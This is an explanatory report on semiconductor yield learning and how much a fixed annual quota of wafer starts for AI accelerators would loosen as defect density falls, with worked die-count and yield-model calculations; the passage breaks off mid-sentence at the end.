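# Yield learning and good accelerator dies per wafer: how much a fixed wafer quota loosens over time

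## From a wafer start to a working accelerator

In semiconductor manufacturing, yield is the share of a factory's output that works. Chipmakers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across in modern factories, and then cut the disc into rectangles called dies. Some dies don't work, and on a new manufacturing process these can make up a large part of the wafer. Over the following months and years, engineers trace the causes and remove them, so the same wafer with the same design gives more good dies than before, an improvement the industry calls yield learning.

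Customers care about yield because a wafer costs about the same however many of its dies work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that a wafer costs about $17,500 on the 5 nm generation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and about $20,000 on the 3 nm generation. AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are processors for the bulk arithmetic of training and running neural networks. The four leading American designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, or roughly 345,000 wafers based on Epoch AI's wafer counts.

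Yield also matters to any attempt to limit how many AI chips the world makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let a council, at first the United States and China, limit total annual production of AI chips. If the limit counted wafers entering production instead of finished chips, output could still grow as yield improved. If the world fixed the number of wafers it starts for AI chips each year, how much would accelerator output still grow with no new chip design?

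### Following one wafer

A wafer start is one blank 300 mm wafer entering production. Over the next few months, the factory builds circuits on it layer by layer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch material away or deposit more, and the cycle repeats many times.

*Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of 2014 lecture notes by Leachman, separates line yield, the share of whole wafers that survive processing, from die yield, the share of dies that work on the surviving wafers. Yield is still counted this way. Wafers are lost when they are damaged in handling, or when a machine skips a step, repeats one or runs the wrong recipe. Inspections during processing catch some of these problems, and an electrical test of special test patterns, almost always done just before the wafer leaves the fabrication area, catches more. Both kinds of check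 usually sample the wafer and ignore the dies at its edge, so a fault confined to the edge goes undetected and shows up later as dead dies.

Next comes wafer probe, where a tester makes electrical contact with each die to check whether it works. For large dies, this is usually the step with the largest loss. Epoch AI reports that typically 50–85% of dies pass at advanced process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5 or N3), with a lower share for larger dies. Many failures come from defects, which Leachman defines as physical anomalies that make a circuit fail, such as a particle that shorts two wires or a pinhole in an insulator. Makers can sometimes still sell a defective die by switching off the faulty block, a practice known as salvage.

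The factory then cuts the wafer up and sends the good dies to packaging. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts the logic die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. Failures here cost more than failures at probe, because a bad package wastes its logic dies and its memory. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for systems that combine several dies, includes failures from bad electrical bonds, misaligned dies, and dies that were already faulty but passed testing, since no test covers every fault. Epoch AI models yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, and lower yields for CoWoS-L, the more complicated version that TSMC introduced for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

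Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer takes about ten weeks to become a shipped accelerator, with a range of eight to fourteen. Fabricating the wafer takes months before that. The accelerators that ship on the day a cap takes effect therefore come from wafers that entered the factory months earlier.

### The reticle limit and the price of large dies

Lithography machines print a wafer one rectangle at a time, from a pattern on a plate called a mask or reticle. A die printed in a single exposure can be no larger than the largest rectangle the optics can expose. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* page, which describes a machine for the 5 and 3 nm nodes, gives a maximum field of 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². A reticle-sized die is close to this size.

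Accelerator designers make dies nearly as large as the reticle limit allows. The die in NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 mm², according to NVIDIA's white paper, which is 95% of the field. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin GPU joins two reticle-limited dies in one package with up to 288 GB of memory. Google also designs up to the limit, according to KSL's *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*, a Reuters story from September 2026.

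Dies this big are not an obvious choice. Graening and colleagues compared the costs of dividing a hypothetical 800 mm² processor into 4 to 64 smaller dies. At 3 nm, the cheapest version they show has nine dies of 88 mm² each. That result depends on an assumed 0.5 defects per square centimetre and would change with a cleaner process. The comparison also leaves out performance. Every cut through a processor adds interface circuits on both sides, and the design has to cope with delay on the signals that cross. NVIDIA says it uses reticle-limited dies in Rubin for density and efficiency. Designers seem to have accepted losing many dies in exchange for these benefits.

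A factory could in principle exceed the limit by stitching several exposures together into one die, but Graening and colleagues apply a yield penalty for every stitch. The limit is not about to rise either. ASML's next generation of machines, called High-NA, prints finer detail but has a field of 26 × 16.5 mm, half the present size (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). ASML is working on larger masks that would let these machines print dies as large as today's biggest, and KSL gives 2033 as the target for volume production.

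Defects lower the yield of large dies more than that of small ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a wafer has 30 killing defects, each on a different die. If the wafer holds 60 large dies, 30 survive, a yield of 50%. If it holds 600 dies of a tenth the size, 570 survive, a yield of 95%. If the factory then halves the number of defects to 15, the wafer of large dies goes from 30 good ones to 45, a gain of 50%, while the wafer of small dies goes from 570 to 585, a gain of less than 3%. Real defects sometimes share a die, and the proper yield formulas allow for that, but the direction is the same. Large dies gain the most from a cleaner process, which is why yield learning could matter so much for a cap on AI chips in particular.

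Film thickness is often hard to control near the edge of a wafer, and Leachman notes that edge losses grow with die size.

### Output per wafer start

Multiplying the surviving shares together gives the number of accelerators:

accelerators = wafer starts × line yield × gross dies per wafer × sellable yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

In symbols, A = W × L × G × Y × P ÷ k. Gross dies per wafer (G) is the number of complete dies that fit on the wafer, working or not. Sellable yield (Y) is the share of those that meet a product's specification, including dies with some blocks switched off. Packaging yield (P) is the share of attempted packages that work. The number of large compute dies in each accelerator (k) is one for the H100 and two for Rubin.

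Epoch AI does nearly the same calculation in reverse, going from accelerators to wafers by dividing the number of accelerators by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. It leaves out line yield because it counts wafers when they leave the factory. A cap on wafer starts applies to wafers when they enter, so the formula here needs line yield, L.

The following calculation assumes 1,000 wafer starts and an accelerator with two dies. The values are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe any particular product.

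| Step | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts (W) | 1,000 | 1,000 wafers |
| Line yield (L) | 98% | 980 wafers |
| Gross dies per wafer (G) | 60 | 58,800 dies |
| Sellable yield (Y) | 60% | 35,280 good dies |
| Dies per accelerator (k) | 2 | 17,640 pairs |
| Packaging yield (P) | 95% | 16,758 accelerators |

That is just under 17 accelerators per wafer start. The loosening factor, F, compares this figure at two dates: good output per wafer start at the later date, divided by good output per wafer start when the cap began, for an unchanged chip design. Written out with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later,

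F = (L₁ ÷ L₀) × (G₁ ÷ G₀) × (Y₁ ÷ Y₀) × (P₁ ÷ P₀)

The number of dies per accelerator cancels because the design is fixed, and gross dies per wafer very nearly cancels because the die area does not change. If sellable yield in the example rises from 60% to 75% and nothing else changes, F is 1.25. If packaging yield also rises from 95% to 98%, F is about 1.29. When factories use the whole quota every year, F is the growth in annual output. Accelerators ship long after their wafers are started, so dividing this month's shipments by this month's starts would mix batches of different ages. Both sides of the comparison should instead follow a batch of wafers from start to finish.

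None of the yields can exceed 100%, so with gross dies fixed, F can never be larger than 1 ÷ (L₀ × Y₀ × P₀), which is 1.79 in the example. This limit depends heavily on how far along the learning curve a product is when the cap begins. Using Epoch AI's range for die yield, a cap that began when 50% of dies passed could loosen by a factor of at most 2 through die yield, and one that began at 85% by at most about 1.18.

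The formula also assumes that packaging lines and memory makers can keep up with the extra dies, which would have been doubtful in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers consumed about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and about 90% of the world HBM market that year, and it thinks packaging and memory were the likely bottleneck in 2024 and 2025. F measures the growth that a wafer quota permits, and shortages elsewhere in the supply chain can keep actual growth below it.

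### What counts as the same design

F is informative only if the design stays the same, which here means that the architecture, die area and node family are all unchanged. A node family includes later variants of a node. For example, TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process, which belongs to the N5 family. If a variant shrinks the die, the design no longer counts as the same, because more dies fit on each wafer.

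F excludes gains from new architectures and new nodes. New designs would certainly loosen a wafer cap, probably by more than yield learning does, but gains that large would obscure the effect F is meant to isolate. The step from NVIDIA's A100 to the H100, for example, changed both the architecture and the node, and by NVIDIA's account the H100 has about six times the peak computing throughput. Only a little of that comes from a 22% increase in the number of processor blocks. The rest comes from faster blocks, a lower-precision number format and higher clock speeds.

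A corrected mask is the first of two borderline cases. Blackwell's packaging began with low yields, and Epoch AI reports that a mask change had resolved them by late 2024. The chip's architecture and die area did not change, and a customer would call it the same product. But the improvement came from redrawing part of the design in a single step, so it is weak evidence of how fast a factory learns.

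The other is a fuller version of the same die. The complete H100 die has 144 processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The main H100 product uses 132 of them, and a version on a standard expansion card uses 114. If defects became rare enough, NVIDIA could sell the die with all 144 switched on, giving each one 9% more active blocks than the main product. The number of accelerators per wafer would not rise, and could fall, since fewer dies would meet the stricter specification. F counts accelerators, so a gain in computing power per die needs a separate figure, as does any jump from a corrected mask.

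## Counting dies on a wafer and predicting how many are free of defects

Two terms in the output formula depend on the die itself, the number of dies that fit on a wafer and the share of them that work. The number is set by geometry and doesn't change unless the design does. The share rises as defects become rarer, and a few simple formulas predict by how much.

From here on, the reference die has an area of 814 mm², the figure NVIDIA (2022) gives for GH100, the die inside the H100. The calculation uses no other property of GH100, so the results apply to any product of about the same size.

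### How many dies fit

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², which would be enough for 86.8 reference dies if rectangles could tile a circle. They can't, and the wafer's edge cuts through some of them. The usual formula subtracts an allowance for these:

gross dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A, which stood for accelerators in the output formula, from now on means the area of one die. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), which models chip production from design to fabrication, uses this version and rounds the answer down. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, so it subtracts one die for every diagonal's length of edge. For the reference die, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4 = 63.4, or 63 whole dies. About 27% of the silicon is wasted even before accounting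 for defects.

Published die counts differ, partly because people make different allowances for unusable area. The die calculator from TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, takes as inputs the width of the saw lanes, the width of the unusable ring at the wafer's edge (the edge exclusion), and the space that test sites take up. For a large die, the edge matters more than the lanes. If the reference die measures 26 × 31.3 mm, which is a guess at its shape, adding a 0.1 mm lane lowers the formula's count by about half a die, while a 3 mm edge exclusion lowers it by three.

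These settings only lower the count, so they don't explain why some published figures are higher. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) gives 72 "full die" chips of 814 mm² per wafer, in a comparison of Cerebras' wafer-sized processor with an H100-like chip. The method of counting isn't shown, but the figure likely includes partial dies. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* also starts from 72 candidates per wafer, for a slightly smaller NVIDIA die of 762 mm². Those 72 consist of 47 good dies, 21 defective ones and 4 partial ones that run off the wafer's edge. That leaves 68 whole dies, which matches the usual formula for a die of that area. The reference die is 7% larger, so a count of 72 whole dies seems too high.

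The usual formula is approximate and does not account for the die's shape. In *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, De Vries (2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts and worked out coefficients that make them accurate enough to use. He found that the mean of the die's width and height captures the effect of shape. The formula probably gives a slightly low count for the reference die. Drawing the grid for a 26 × 31.3 mm die, with 0.1 mm lanes and a 3 mm edge exclusion, gives 67 whole dies in nine rows.

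The difference hardly matters for a wafer quota, because the die count cancels out of the loosening factor when the same count is used for both years. Using 63 from one source for the first year and 72 from another for the second would introduce a false 14% gain. The rest of this report assumes 63 dies on the reference wafer.

### Defects scattered at random

At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², the 63 dies have about 51 killing defects in total. Defects that land at random often hit dies that are already ruined, so more dies survive than the 12 that would be left if each defect hit a different die.

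Leachman works this out by following a single die. Suppose the wafer has area S. A defect that lands at random misses the die with probability 1 − A/S. The wafer has D0 × S defects in total, and the die works only if every one of them misses, so

defect-free yield = (1 − A/S)^(D0 × S)

When the die is much smaller than the wafer, this expression is very close to a simpler one, known as the Poisson yield formula:

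defect-free yield = exp(−A × D0)

The area has to be in square centimetres if the defect density is per square centimetre, so A is 8.14 for the reference die. Some sources, including Cerebras, quote defects per square millimetre, which makes the figure for the same density a hundred times smaller. At 0.1 per cm², the longer expression gives 44.1% and the Poisson formula 44.3%, so the simpler formula loses little accuracy even for a die this large.

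So about 28 of the 63 dies are clean. By the same reasoning, about 23 have exactly one defect, and many of those might be salvageable. The other 12 have two or more. These are averages over many wafers. By chance alone, the number of clean dies on a single wafer would typically differ from the average by about four in either direction.

Under the Poisson formula, the defect densities from different production steps add up and their yields multiply. Lowering the total defect density D0 therefore multiplies the yield by exp(A × the drop in D0), whichever step the defects came from and however many other defects remain. For the reference die, removing a source of 0.01 defects per cm² multiplies the yield by exp(0.0814), or about 1.085.

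### Why clustered defects raise yield

Real defects are less evenly scattered than this. Leachman notes that their density varies widely from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and batch to batch. For a given average density, this variation raises yield.

Suppose half of all wafers have no defects and the other half have 0.2 per cm², so the average is still 0.1. The clean wafers yield 100% and the others 19.6%, for an average of about 60%, compared with the 44% that the Poisson formula gives for the same average defect density. The yield is higher because when defects are crowded together, more of them fall on dies that other defects have already ruined.

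B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs turned this into a general method. He let the defect density D follow some probability distribution f(D) with mean D0, and averaged the Poisson yield over it:

defect-free yield = ∫ exp(−A × D) f(D) dD

Each of the standard formulas comes from a different choice of f. Writing x for A × D0, the average number of defects per die:

| How defect density varies | Defect-free yield | Name |
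|---|---|---|
| Not at all | exp(−x) | Poisson |
| A triangle from 0 to 2 × D0, peaking at D0 | ((1 − exp(−x)) ÷ x)² | Murphy |
| An exponential distribution | 1 ÷ (1 + x) | Seeds |
| A gamma distribution | (1 + x ÷ α)^(−α) | Negative binomial |

Murphy's formula contains a square because its triangular distribution of defect densities is the distribution of the sum of two independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and D0. Averaging exp(−A × D) over one such number gives (1 − exp(−x)) ÷ x, where x = A × D0, and averaging over the sum of two gives that quantity squared.

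An exponential distribution puts most places on the wafer well below the average defect density and a few far above it. This heavy clustering makes the Seeds formula give the highest yields of the four formulas unless α is below 1.

The negative binomial formula covers the whole range through α, the cluster parameter. Confusingly, a low α means a lot of clustering. With α = 1 the formula becomes the Seeds formula, at about 5 it nearly matches Murphy, and as α grows it approaches Poisson. A factory with defect counts for each die can estimate α from their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

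α = μ² ÷ (σ² − μ)

If defects land at random, the variance σ² equals the mean and α is infinite. α shrinks as the variance rises further above the mean. For example, with an average of 0.81 defects per reference die, a variance of about 1.15 would give an α of 2.

All these formulas treat the defect density as constant within each die, even though it varies between dies. This assumption is less plausible for a die that covers more than 1% of the wafer than for a small one. If defect clusters are smaller than the die, dense and clean patches partly average out inside it, so an α measured on small dies will overstate the clustering and predict too high a yield for the large die.

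### Which formula to use

According to Leachman, the Poisson formula is accurate for dies up to about 0.25 cm², or when the average number of defects per die is below one. It is also good enough for estimating the effect of a small change at one production step. For large dies, he recommends the negative binomial formula if there are defect data to set α, and says people often use Murphy's formula when there aren't.

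The reference die can fall on either side of this boundary, depending on defect density. At 0.1 defects per cm², it averages 0.8 defects and the Poisson formula is passable. At 0.2, it averages 1.6 and the formula is likely to be too pessimistic. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* makes the same criticism of the formula in general.

Published cost models usually use the negative binomial. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) calls it and the Seeds formula the most widely used. There is much less agreement about α. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design* assumes ranges of 1 to 3 for a 65 nm process, 4 to 8 for 45 nm and 2 to 5 for 28 nm. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) quotes 10 for 7 nm. For the reference die at 0.2 defects per cm², raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the predicted yield from 38% to 22%. Outsiders who estimate the yield of a particular product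 often avoid choosing α by using Murphy's model, as Tom's Hardware did.

Yield models are not named consistently. *Test Yield Models*, a web reference for chip engineers, calls exp(−√x) the Seeds model and 1 ÷ (1 + x) the exponential model. In a letter now posted on the page, a reader named Kimo Cummings says that exp(−√x) was an empirical formula from Gordon Moore and that R. A. Seeds should be credited with 1 ÷ (1 + x). At 0.05 defects per cm², Moore's formula gives the reference die a yield of 53% and Seeds's gives 71%, so an estimate that cites "the Seeds model" is ambiguous without the equation.

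Seeds also suggested raising his formula to a power, to allow for several production layers that each add defects. Engineers now call this the Bose-Einstein formula:

defect-free yield = (1 ÷ (1 + A × DL))^n

Here n is the number of critical layers, where most fatal defects arise, and DL is the defect density of each one. If every layer has the same defect density, the total density D0 is n × DL, and the formula becomes identical to the negative binomial with n in place of α. Feng and Ma therefore use one equation for both, and describe its parameter as either the cluster parameter or the number of critical levels. The reasoning behind the two models is different, so a parameter of 10 in a cost model may represent the number of critical layers rather than the degree of clustering.

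The Murphy model is a sensible default for an accelerator whose α is unknown. The Poisson and Seeds models then show how much the predicted yield could change if defects were less clustered than Murphy assumes, or much more clustered.

### The reference die at three defect densities

These are the yields of the reference die at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 defects per cm², round numbers that span a plausible course of yield learning. The last two columns show the yield at 0.05 divided by the yield at each higher density.

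| Formula | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Gain, 0.20 to 0.05 | Gain, 0.10 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 19.6% | 44.3% | 66.6% | 3.4× | 1.50× |
| Negative binomial, α = 10 | 22.1% | 45.7% | 67.1% | 3.0× | 1.47× |
| Murphy | 24.4% | 46.8% | 67.5% | 2.8× | 1.44× |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 30.4% | 50.5% | 69.0% | 2.3× | 1.37× |
| Seeds | 38.1% | 55.1% | 71.1% | 1.9× | 1.29× |

As defect density falls from 0.20, the Murphy model's estimate rises from about 15 defect-free dies per wafer to 29 and then 43. The Poisson estimate rises from 12 to 42, and the Seeds estimate from 24 to 45. The estimates are close at the lowest density because few dies have more than one defect, so it makes little difference whether defects cluster. Clustering matters much more at 0.20, where the Seeds yield is nearly twice the Poisson yield.

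The formulas therefore give different loosening factors almost entirely because they differ at the starting point. If a cap began while the process was at 0.20, the eventual gain would range from 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold, depending only on the formula. If it began at 0.10, the range would be 1.29-fold to 1.50-fold.

Feng and Ma's cost model gives a rough idea of the yield of large dies a few years ago. In the model, dies lost to defects account for more than half of the total manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm, which is possible only if fewer than half the dies are good. In the table, that would correspond to a defect density of 0.10 or higher under Poisson or Murphy, and somewhat above 0.10 under Seeds.

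### Large dies gain more from the same improvement

For a phone processor of about 100 mm², the usual formula gives 640 dies per wafer. Under the Poisson model, 82% of them are free of defects at 0.20 defects per cm² and 95% at 0.05, so the reduction in defect density raises the number of defect-free dies from 524 to 609, a gain of 16%. The same reduction on the same process raises the number of defect-free accelerator dies per wafer from 12 to 42.

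The choice of formula barely matters for the phone chip either. Seeds gives a gain of 14% and Murphy 16%.

This is because area and defect density enter all of these formulas only as a product. Under Poisson, cutting the defect density by 1% raises the yield by roughly x per cent, where x is again the average number of defects per die. At 0.10 defects per cm², that is 0.8% for the reference die and 0.1% for the phone chip. Clustering weakens the effect, and under the negative binomial formula the yield rises by x ÷ (1 + x ÷ α) per cent. For the reference die, that is about 0.6% with α = 2 and 0.45% under Seeds.

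The advantage of large dies therefore shrinks as defect density falls. Under Murphy's model, lowering the density from 0.20 to 0.10 nearly doubles the number of defect-free reference dies. Halving it again, to 0.05, adds another 44%, and a third halving, to 0.025, would add only about 21%.

### Why a defect density can't move between formulas

Factories can measure defects directly, but outsiders mostly have to work backwards from a reported yield, and the defect density they get depends on the formula they use. For the same wafer, with a 50% yield on a reference die, the density is 0.085 per cm² under Poisson, 0.091 under Murphy and 0.123 under Seeds. Problems arise when someone puts one of these densities into a different formula or applies it to a die of a different size.

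Suppose the only public figure is that a 100 mm² chip yields 80%. The implied defect density is 0.22 per cm² under Poisson, 0.23 under Murphy and 0.25 under Seeds. These densities are close, but for the larger reference die, the same formulas give yields of 16%, 21% and 33%. The yield of a small die gives too little information about defect clustering to predict the yield of a large one. Mixing the formulas widens the range further. The Seeds density in the Poisson formula gives 13%, and the Poisson density in the Seeds formula gives 36%.

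The Bose-Einstein formula is the easiest to misuse because its defect density is per layer. *Yield Models*, a set of lecture slides, warns that this is not the same quantity as the density in the Poisson formula, and PDF Solutions, which sells yield-analysis software, offers a calculator to convert between the two. For a process with ten critical layers at 0.01 defects per cm² each, the Bose-Einstein formula predicts a 46% yield for the reference die. Putting 0.01 into the Poisson formula would give 92%, while using the total of 0.1 for every layer in the Bose-Einstein formula would give about one good die in 400.

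The defect density in some models includes defects that may do no harm. Graening and colleagues multiply by a critical area ratio because a defect of a given size is less likely to cause a fault on an older process with coarser features. Putting a defect density from such a model straight into the formulas here would give too low a yield.

The safest approach is to start from the observed yield of the large die and use one formula throughout, which removes much of the disagreement between formulas. If the reference die starts with a defect-free yield of 50% and the defect density halves, the yield rises 1.41-fold under the Poisson formula, 1.40-fold under Murphy and 1.33-fold under Seeds. If the yield starts at 20% and the defect density falls by three quarters, the gains are 3.3-fold, 3.2-fold and 2.5-fold. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than the one in the table, where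 the formulas share a defect density and give different starting yields.

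## How factories find and remove the causes of lost dies

Defect density falls because engineers find and fix the causes of lost dies one at a time. A cause might be a dirty machine, a bad recipe, or two shapes on a mask that sit too close together. The most detailed public account of this work comes from Leachman and C. Neil Berglund's survey of five chip companies in 2002 and 2003. The chips in it are long out of date, but more recent accounts describe much the same methods with more automation.

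### From a dead die to its cause

The search starts while the wafers are still in production. Machines scan a sample of wafers at several points in the process, keeping them in the same order each time, so engineers can tell which defects have appeared since the last scan. Because some defects are harmless, engineers later lay the map of defects over the map of failed dies and calculate each defect type's kill rate, which is how often a defect of that type ruins the die it lands on.

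The patterns for electrical testing sit in the scribe lines, the strips between dies where the saw will cut. Factories run a full test at the end of production and typically a shorter one just after adding the first layer of metal wiring. These tests can reveal problems that a scanner cannot detect.

At wafer probe, engineers learn which dies failed and where they were on the wafer. They stack the maps from many wafers and look for patterns. Failed dies around the edge often mean that a film there is incomplete or peeling. A checkerboard suggests a fault that repeats with each lithography exposure, and doughnut-shaped patterns sometimes come from badly calibrated equipment. When whole rows fail, the tester may be at fault. Companies in the survey found mistakes in test programs and probe cards that weren't touching the dies properly, and correcting these problems raises the yield without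 any change to the wafers.

A pattern narrows the search but doesn't identify the machine. To find the cause, engineers compare the histories of the bad lots (batches of wafers that travel through the factory together) and look for something they share, such as one chamber of one machine, a long wait between two steps, or a long time since the last maintenance. They may then physically examine a failed die to confirm the cause.

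Factories usually have many suspects at once, so they estimate how much yield each one costs and work on the largest. Leachman gives an example:

| Cause | Average yield loss |
|---|---|
| Bursts of defects traced to particular machines | 7% |
| Losses at the wafer's edge | 6% |
| Shapes missing from metal layers | 3% |
| Failures at electrical test | 3% |
| Shapes missing from implant layers | 2% |
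| Background random defects of all kinds | 23% |

Background defects are the largest item but not the easiest to reduce, because they come from many separate causes. The biggest two each account for a 3.8% loss. Engineers also compare the total, 44% here, with the actual loss to see how much they still can't explain.

This method favours problems that leave visible evidence. "We work on the problems that we can see," one company told the researchers. A scanner detects particles well but may miss a layout that prints badly in one corner of every die. Leachman thinks this is an important reason some companies underestimated their systematic losses.

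The fix may be as simple as a new cleaning schedule, or it may require a new mask. The surveyed companies typically made many mask changes early in the life of the first products on a process. Some were made purely to improve yield, and the number of those was growing with each generation. Fixes can also go wrong, and several companies saw yields crash after a seemingly harmless change to a solvent or the water supply.

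### Random and systematic loss

Systematic loss has a repeating cause or pattern, in time or across the wafer. Random loss comes from the steady background of scattered defects. Leachman treats die yield as the product of the two surviving shares:

die yield = Ys × Yr

Here Ys is the yield with only systematic losses, and Yr is the yield with only random defects. Under the Poisson formula, Yr is exp(−A × D0).

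One way to separate them uses only a map of good and bad dies. Engineers treat each pair of neighbouring dies as a single die of twice the area, which works only if both halves work. They repeat this for groups of three, four and so on, then plot the logarithm of the yield against area. The slope gives D0, and extending the line back to zero area gives Ys. This method can only separate losses that grow with area from losses that don't. Edge losses grow with die size, so part of them is wrongly counted in D0.

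Leachman's other method starts from the highest-yielding position on the wafer, where systematic loss is presumably absent. In his example, 755 wafers had an average yield of 43.1%, and the best of 372 candidate positions yielded 57%. Some of that difference is luck, because the best of 372 positions will beat the average even if all are equally good. After correcting for this, he estimates Yr at 51.8%, which makes Ys 83.2%. Removing every systematic problem would have raised the yield to 51.8%, and random defects would still have ruined almost half of the dies.

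Systematic problems tend to cause most die losses early on. Nobody fully understands a new process's recipes and machine settings yet, and a wrong setting can kill dies in the same place on every wafer. These problems are quicker to fix than random defects because engineers can trace the pattern. Reducing random defects requires making the equipment and the whole process cleaner.

Large problems also obscure smaller ones. Suppose transistor faults ruin 60% of dies and wiring faults independently ruin 20%. The yield is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, and fixing the wiring alone would add only 8 percentage points. Once the transistor faults are fixed, fixing the same wiring faults would add 20 points. Leachman found that transistor problems dominated during development and early production and wiring problems dominated later, although the wiring problems had been there from the start.

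### What the 2002–2003 survey found

International Sematech, an industry research consortium, sponsored the survey. The five companies, one in Asia, two in Europe and two in the United States, supplied yields for products, mostly logic chips, on the 350, 250 and 180 nm nodes. To compare dies of different sizes, Leachman and Berglund converted the yields to those of a 0.5 cm² die, assuming that half of the die yield loss was systematic. They fitted a curve in which yield loss falls by a constant percentage every month.

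| Node | Average monthly fall in yield loss | Slowest to fastest | Months to 50% loss | To 40% | To 30% | To 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 4.4% | 1.5–7.7% | 16 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 250 nm | 4.0% | 2.0–4.8% | 22 | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| 180 nm | 6.5% | 2.1–12.0% | 24 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

The months run from the first wafer any participant started on the node to the first time any participant reached the milestone. They describe whichever participant was ahead at each point, which may not have been the same factory throughout.

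Each generation took longer than the last to get losses down to 50%, but the 180 nm node then improved much faster. Cutting losses from 50% to 20%, which means 1.6 times as many good dies, took 39 months on each of the older nodes and 12 months at 180 nm. But Leachman combined the survey with older data from Berkeley and found that yields at both the start of production and maturity had fallen with each generation since 500 nm. Even mature processes seemed unable to reduce losses on a 0.5 cm² die to 10%.

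For 11 products, the survey also separated systematic from random loss. Leachman writes that systematic loss was larger in every case except one 350 nm process, but in his figures it was larger for eight products, equal to random loss for one, and smaller for two. One of those two was made on the newest process, at 130 nm, where random loss was far larger.

The survey's finding that systematic loss dominates even on mature processes probably doesn't apply to accelerators, because the surveyed dies were all small. The biggest was 0.75 cm², less than a tenth of the reference die, and random loss grows quickly with area. The cleanest process in the group had 0.06 random defects per cm² and a Ys of 98%. On that process, the Poisson formula would give the reference die a random-limited yield of 61%, so random defects would cause far more loss than systematic problems. The same is true for all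 11 products, even with the Seeds formula, which gives higher yields. Some systematic losses also grow with die size, including edge losses and the missing shapes that were prominent on large microprocessors.

### Systematic loss on recent nodes

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*, Andrzej Strojwas of PDF Solutions says that factories on older nodes had eliminated most systematic defects by the time volume production began, but that on advanced nodes these defects are still present in early production. Matt Knowles of Siemens says that defects tied to particular layout patterns can reduce yield by up to a few per cent. Both companies sell software for finding such defects, so they have a reason to emphasise them.

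GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, reported that one standard building block in a phone chip made on its 14 nm process left too little space between two electrical contacts. Some of these contacts shorted, ruining more than 5% of dies near the wafer's edge. Engineers had searched the customer's layout for patterns known to cause trouble, and they fixed this one by adjusting the shapes on the mask so that the contacts printed further apart.

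Intel had a different kind of systematic problem on 18A, its newest process in production. "Some wafers are yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more," its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware. Random defects alone cause small differences between wafers, so larger differences suggest that the wafers are being processed differently. Intel later fixed the problem, according to one report. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* points out that consistent wafers can still have too many defects. Intel did not expect industry-standard yields on 18A until 2027.

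### The shape of the learning curve

Forecasting a loosening factor requires a curve that extends past the available data. The survey used an exponential in time:

yield loss at time t = initial yield loss × exp(−λt)

Here λ is the monthly learning rate. At the survey's average rates, yield loss halves in about 15 months at 350 nm, 17 at 250 nm and 10 at 180 nm.

These rates come from a small die and don't apply to a large one. Halving the defect density from 0.20 to 0.10 per cm² cuts the Poisson yield loss of a 100 mm² die from 18% to 10%, but cuts the reference die's loss only from 80% to 56%. It makes more sense to apply the exponential to defect density, which is a property of the process, not the product. Even then, old and new rates are hard to compare. Intel says that defects on 14A, its next process, are falling at the fastest pace since its 22 nm node. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says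 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) cautions that, after 16 years of advances in inspection, Intel may no longer count the same things as defects.

Even if defect density falls at a steady percentage rate, yield gains shrink as fewer defects remain. With λ at 0.045, the reference die's Poisson yield rises by about 7% a month at 0.20 defects per cm², but by less than 2% a month at 0.05.

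This also affects how to read the rates companies announce. TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025) says Intel reported 18A yields rising by 7% a month, and its *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) gives Intel's figure as 7–8%. Notebookcheck describes about 7% as the industry norm. Intel presumably means a relative gain, since seven percentage points a month would total 84 points in a year. A 7% relative gain removes 3% of the loss when it lifts yield from 30% to 32.1%, but 16% when it lifts yield from 70% to 74.9%. Without the actual yield, Intel's figure can't be compared with the survey's, and no process can sustain that rate for long.

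In practice, the learning rate probably also falls over time. At a constant 4.4% a month, the 350 nm node would have needed about 5 months to cut losses from 50% to 40%, 6 more to reach 30% and another 9 to reach 20%. The actual intervals were 1, 10 and 28 months. Engineers who start with the largest causes are left with small ones, and each of those takes about as much investigation as a large one.

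The older tradition in manufacturing measures experience by output instead of time. National Academies' *Manufacturing Systems* (1992) traces the usual formula, a power law, to work by Wright in 1936. For defect density it would be:

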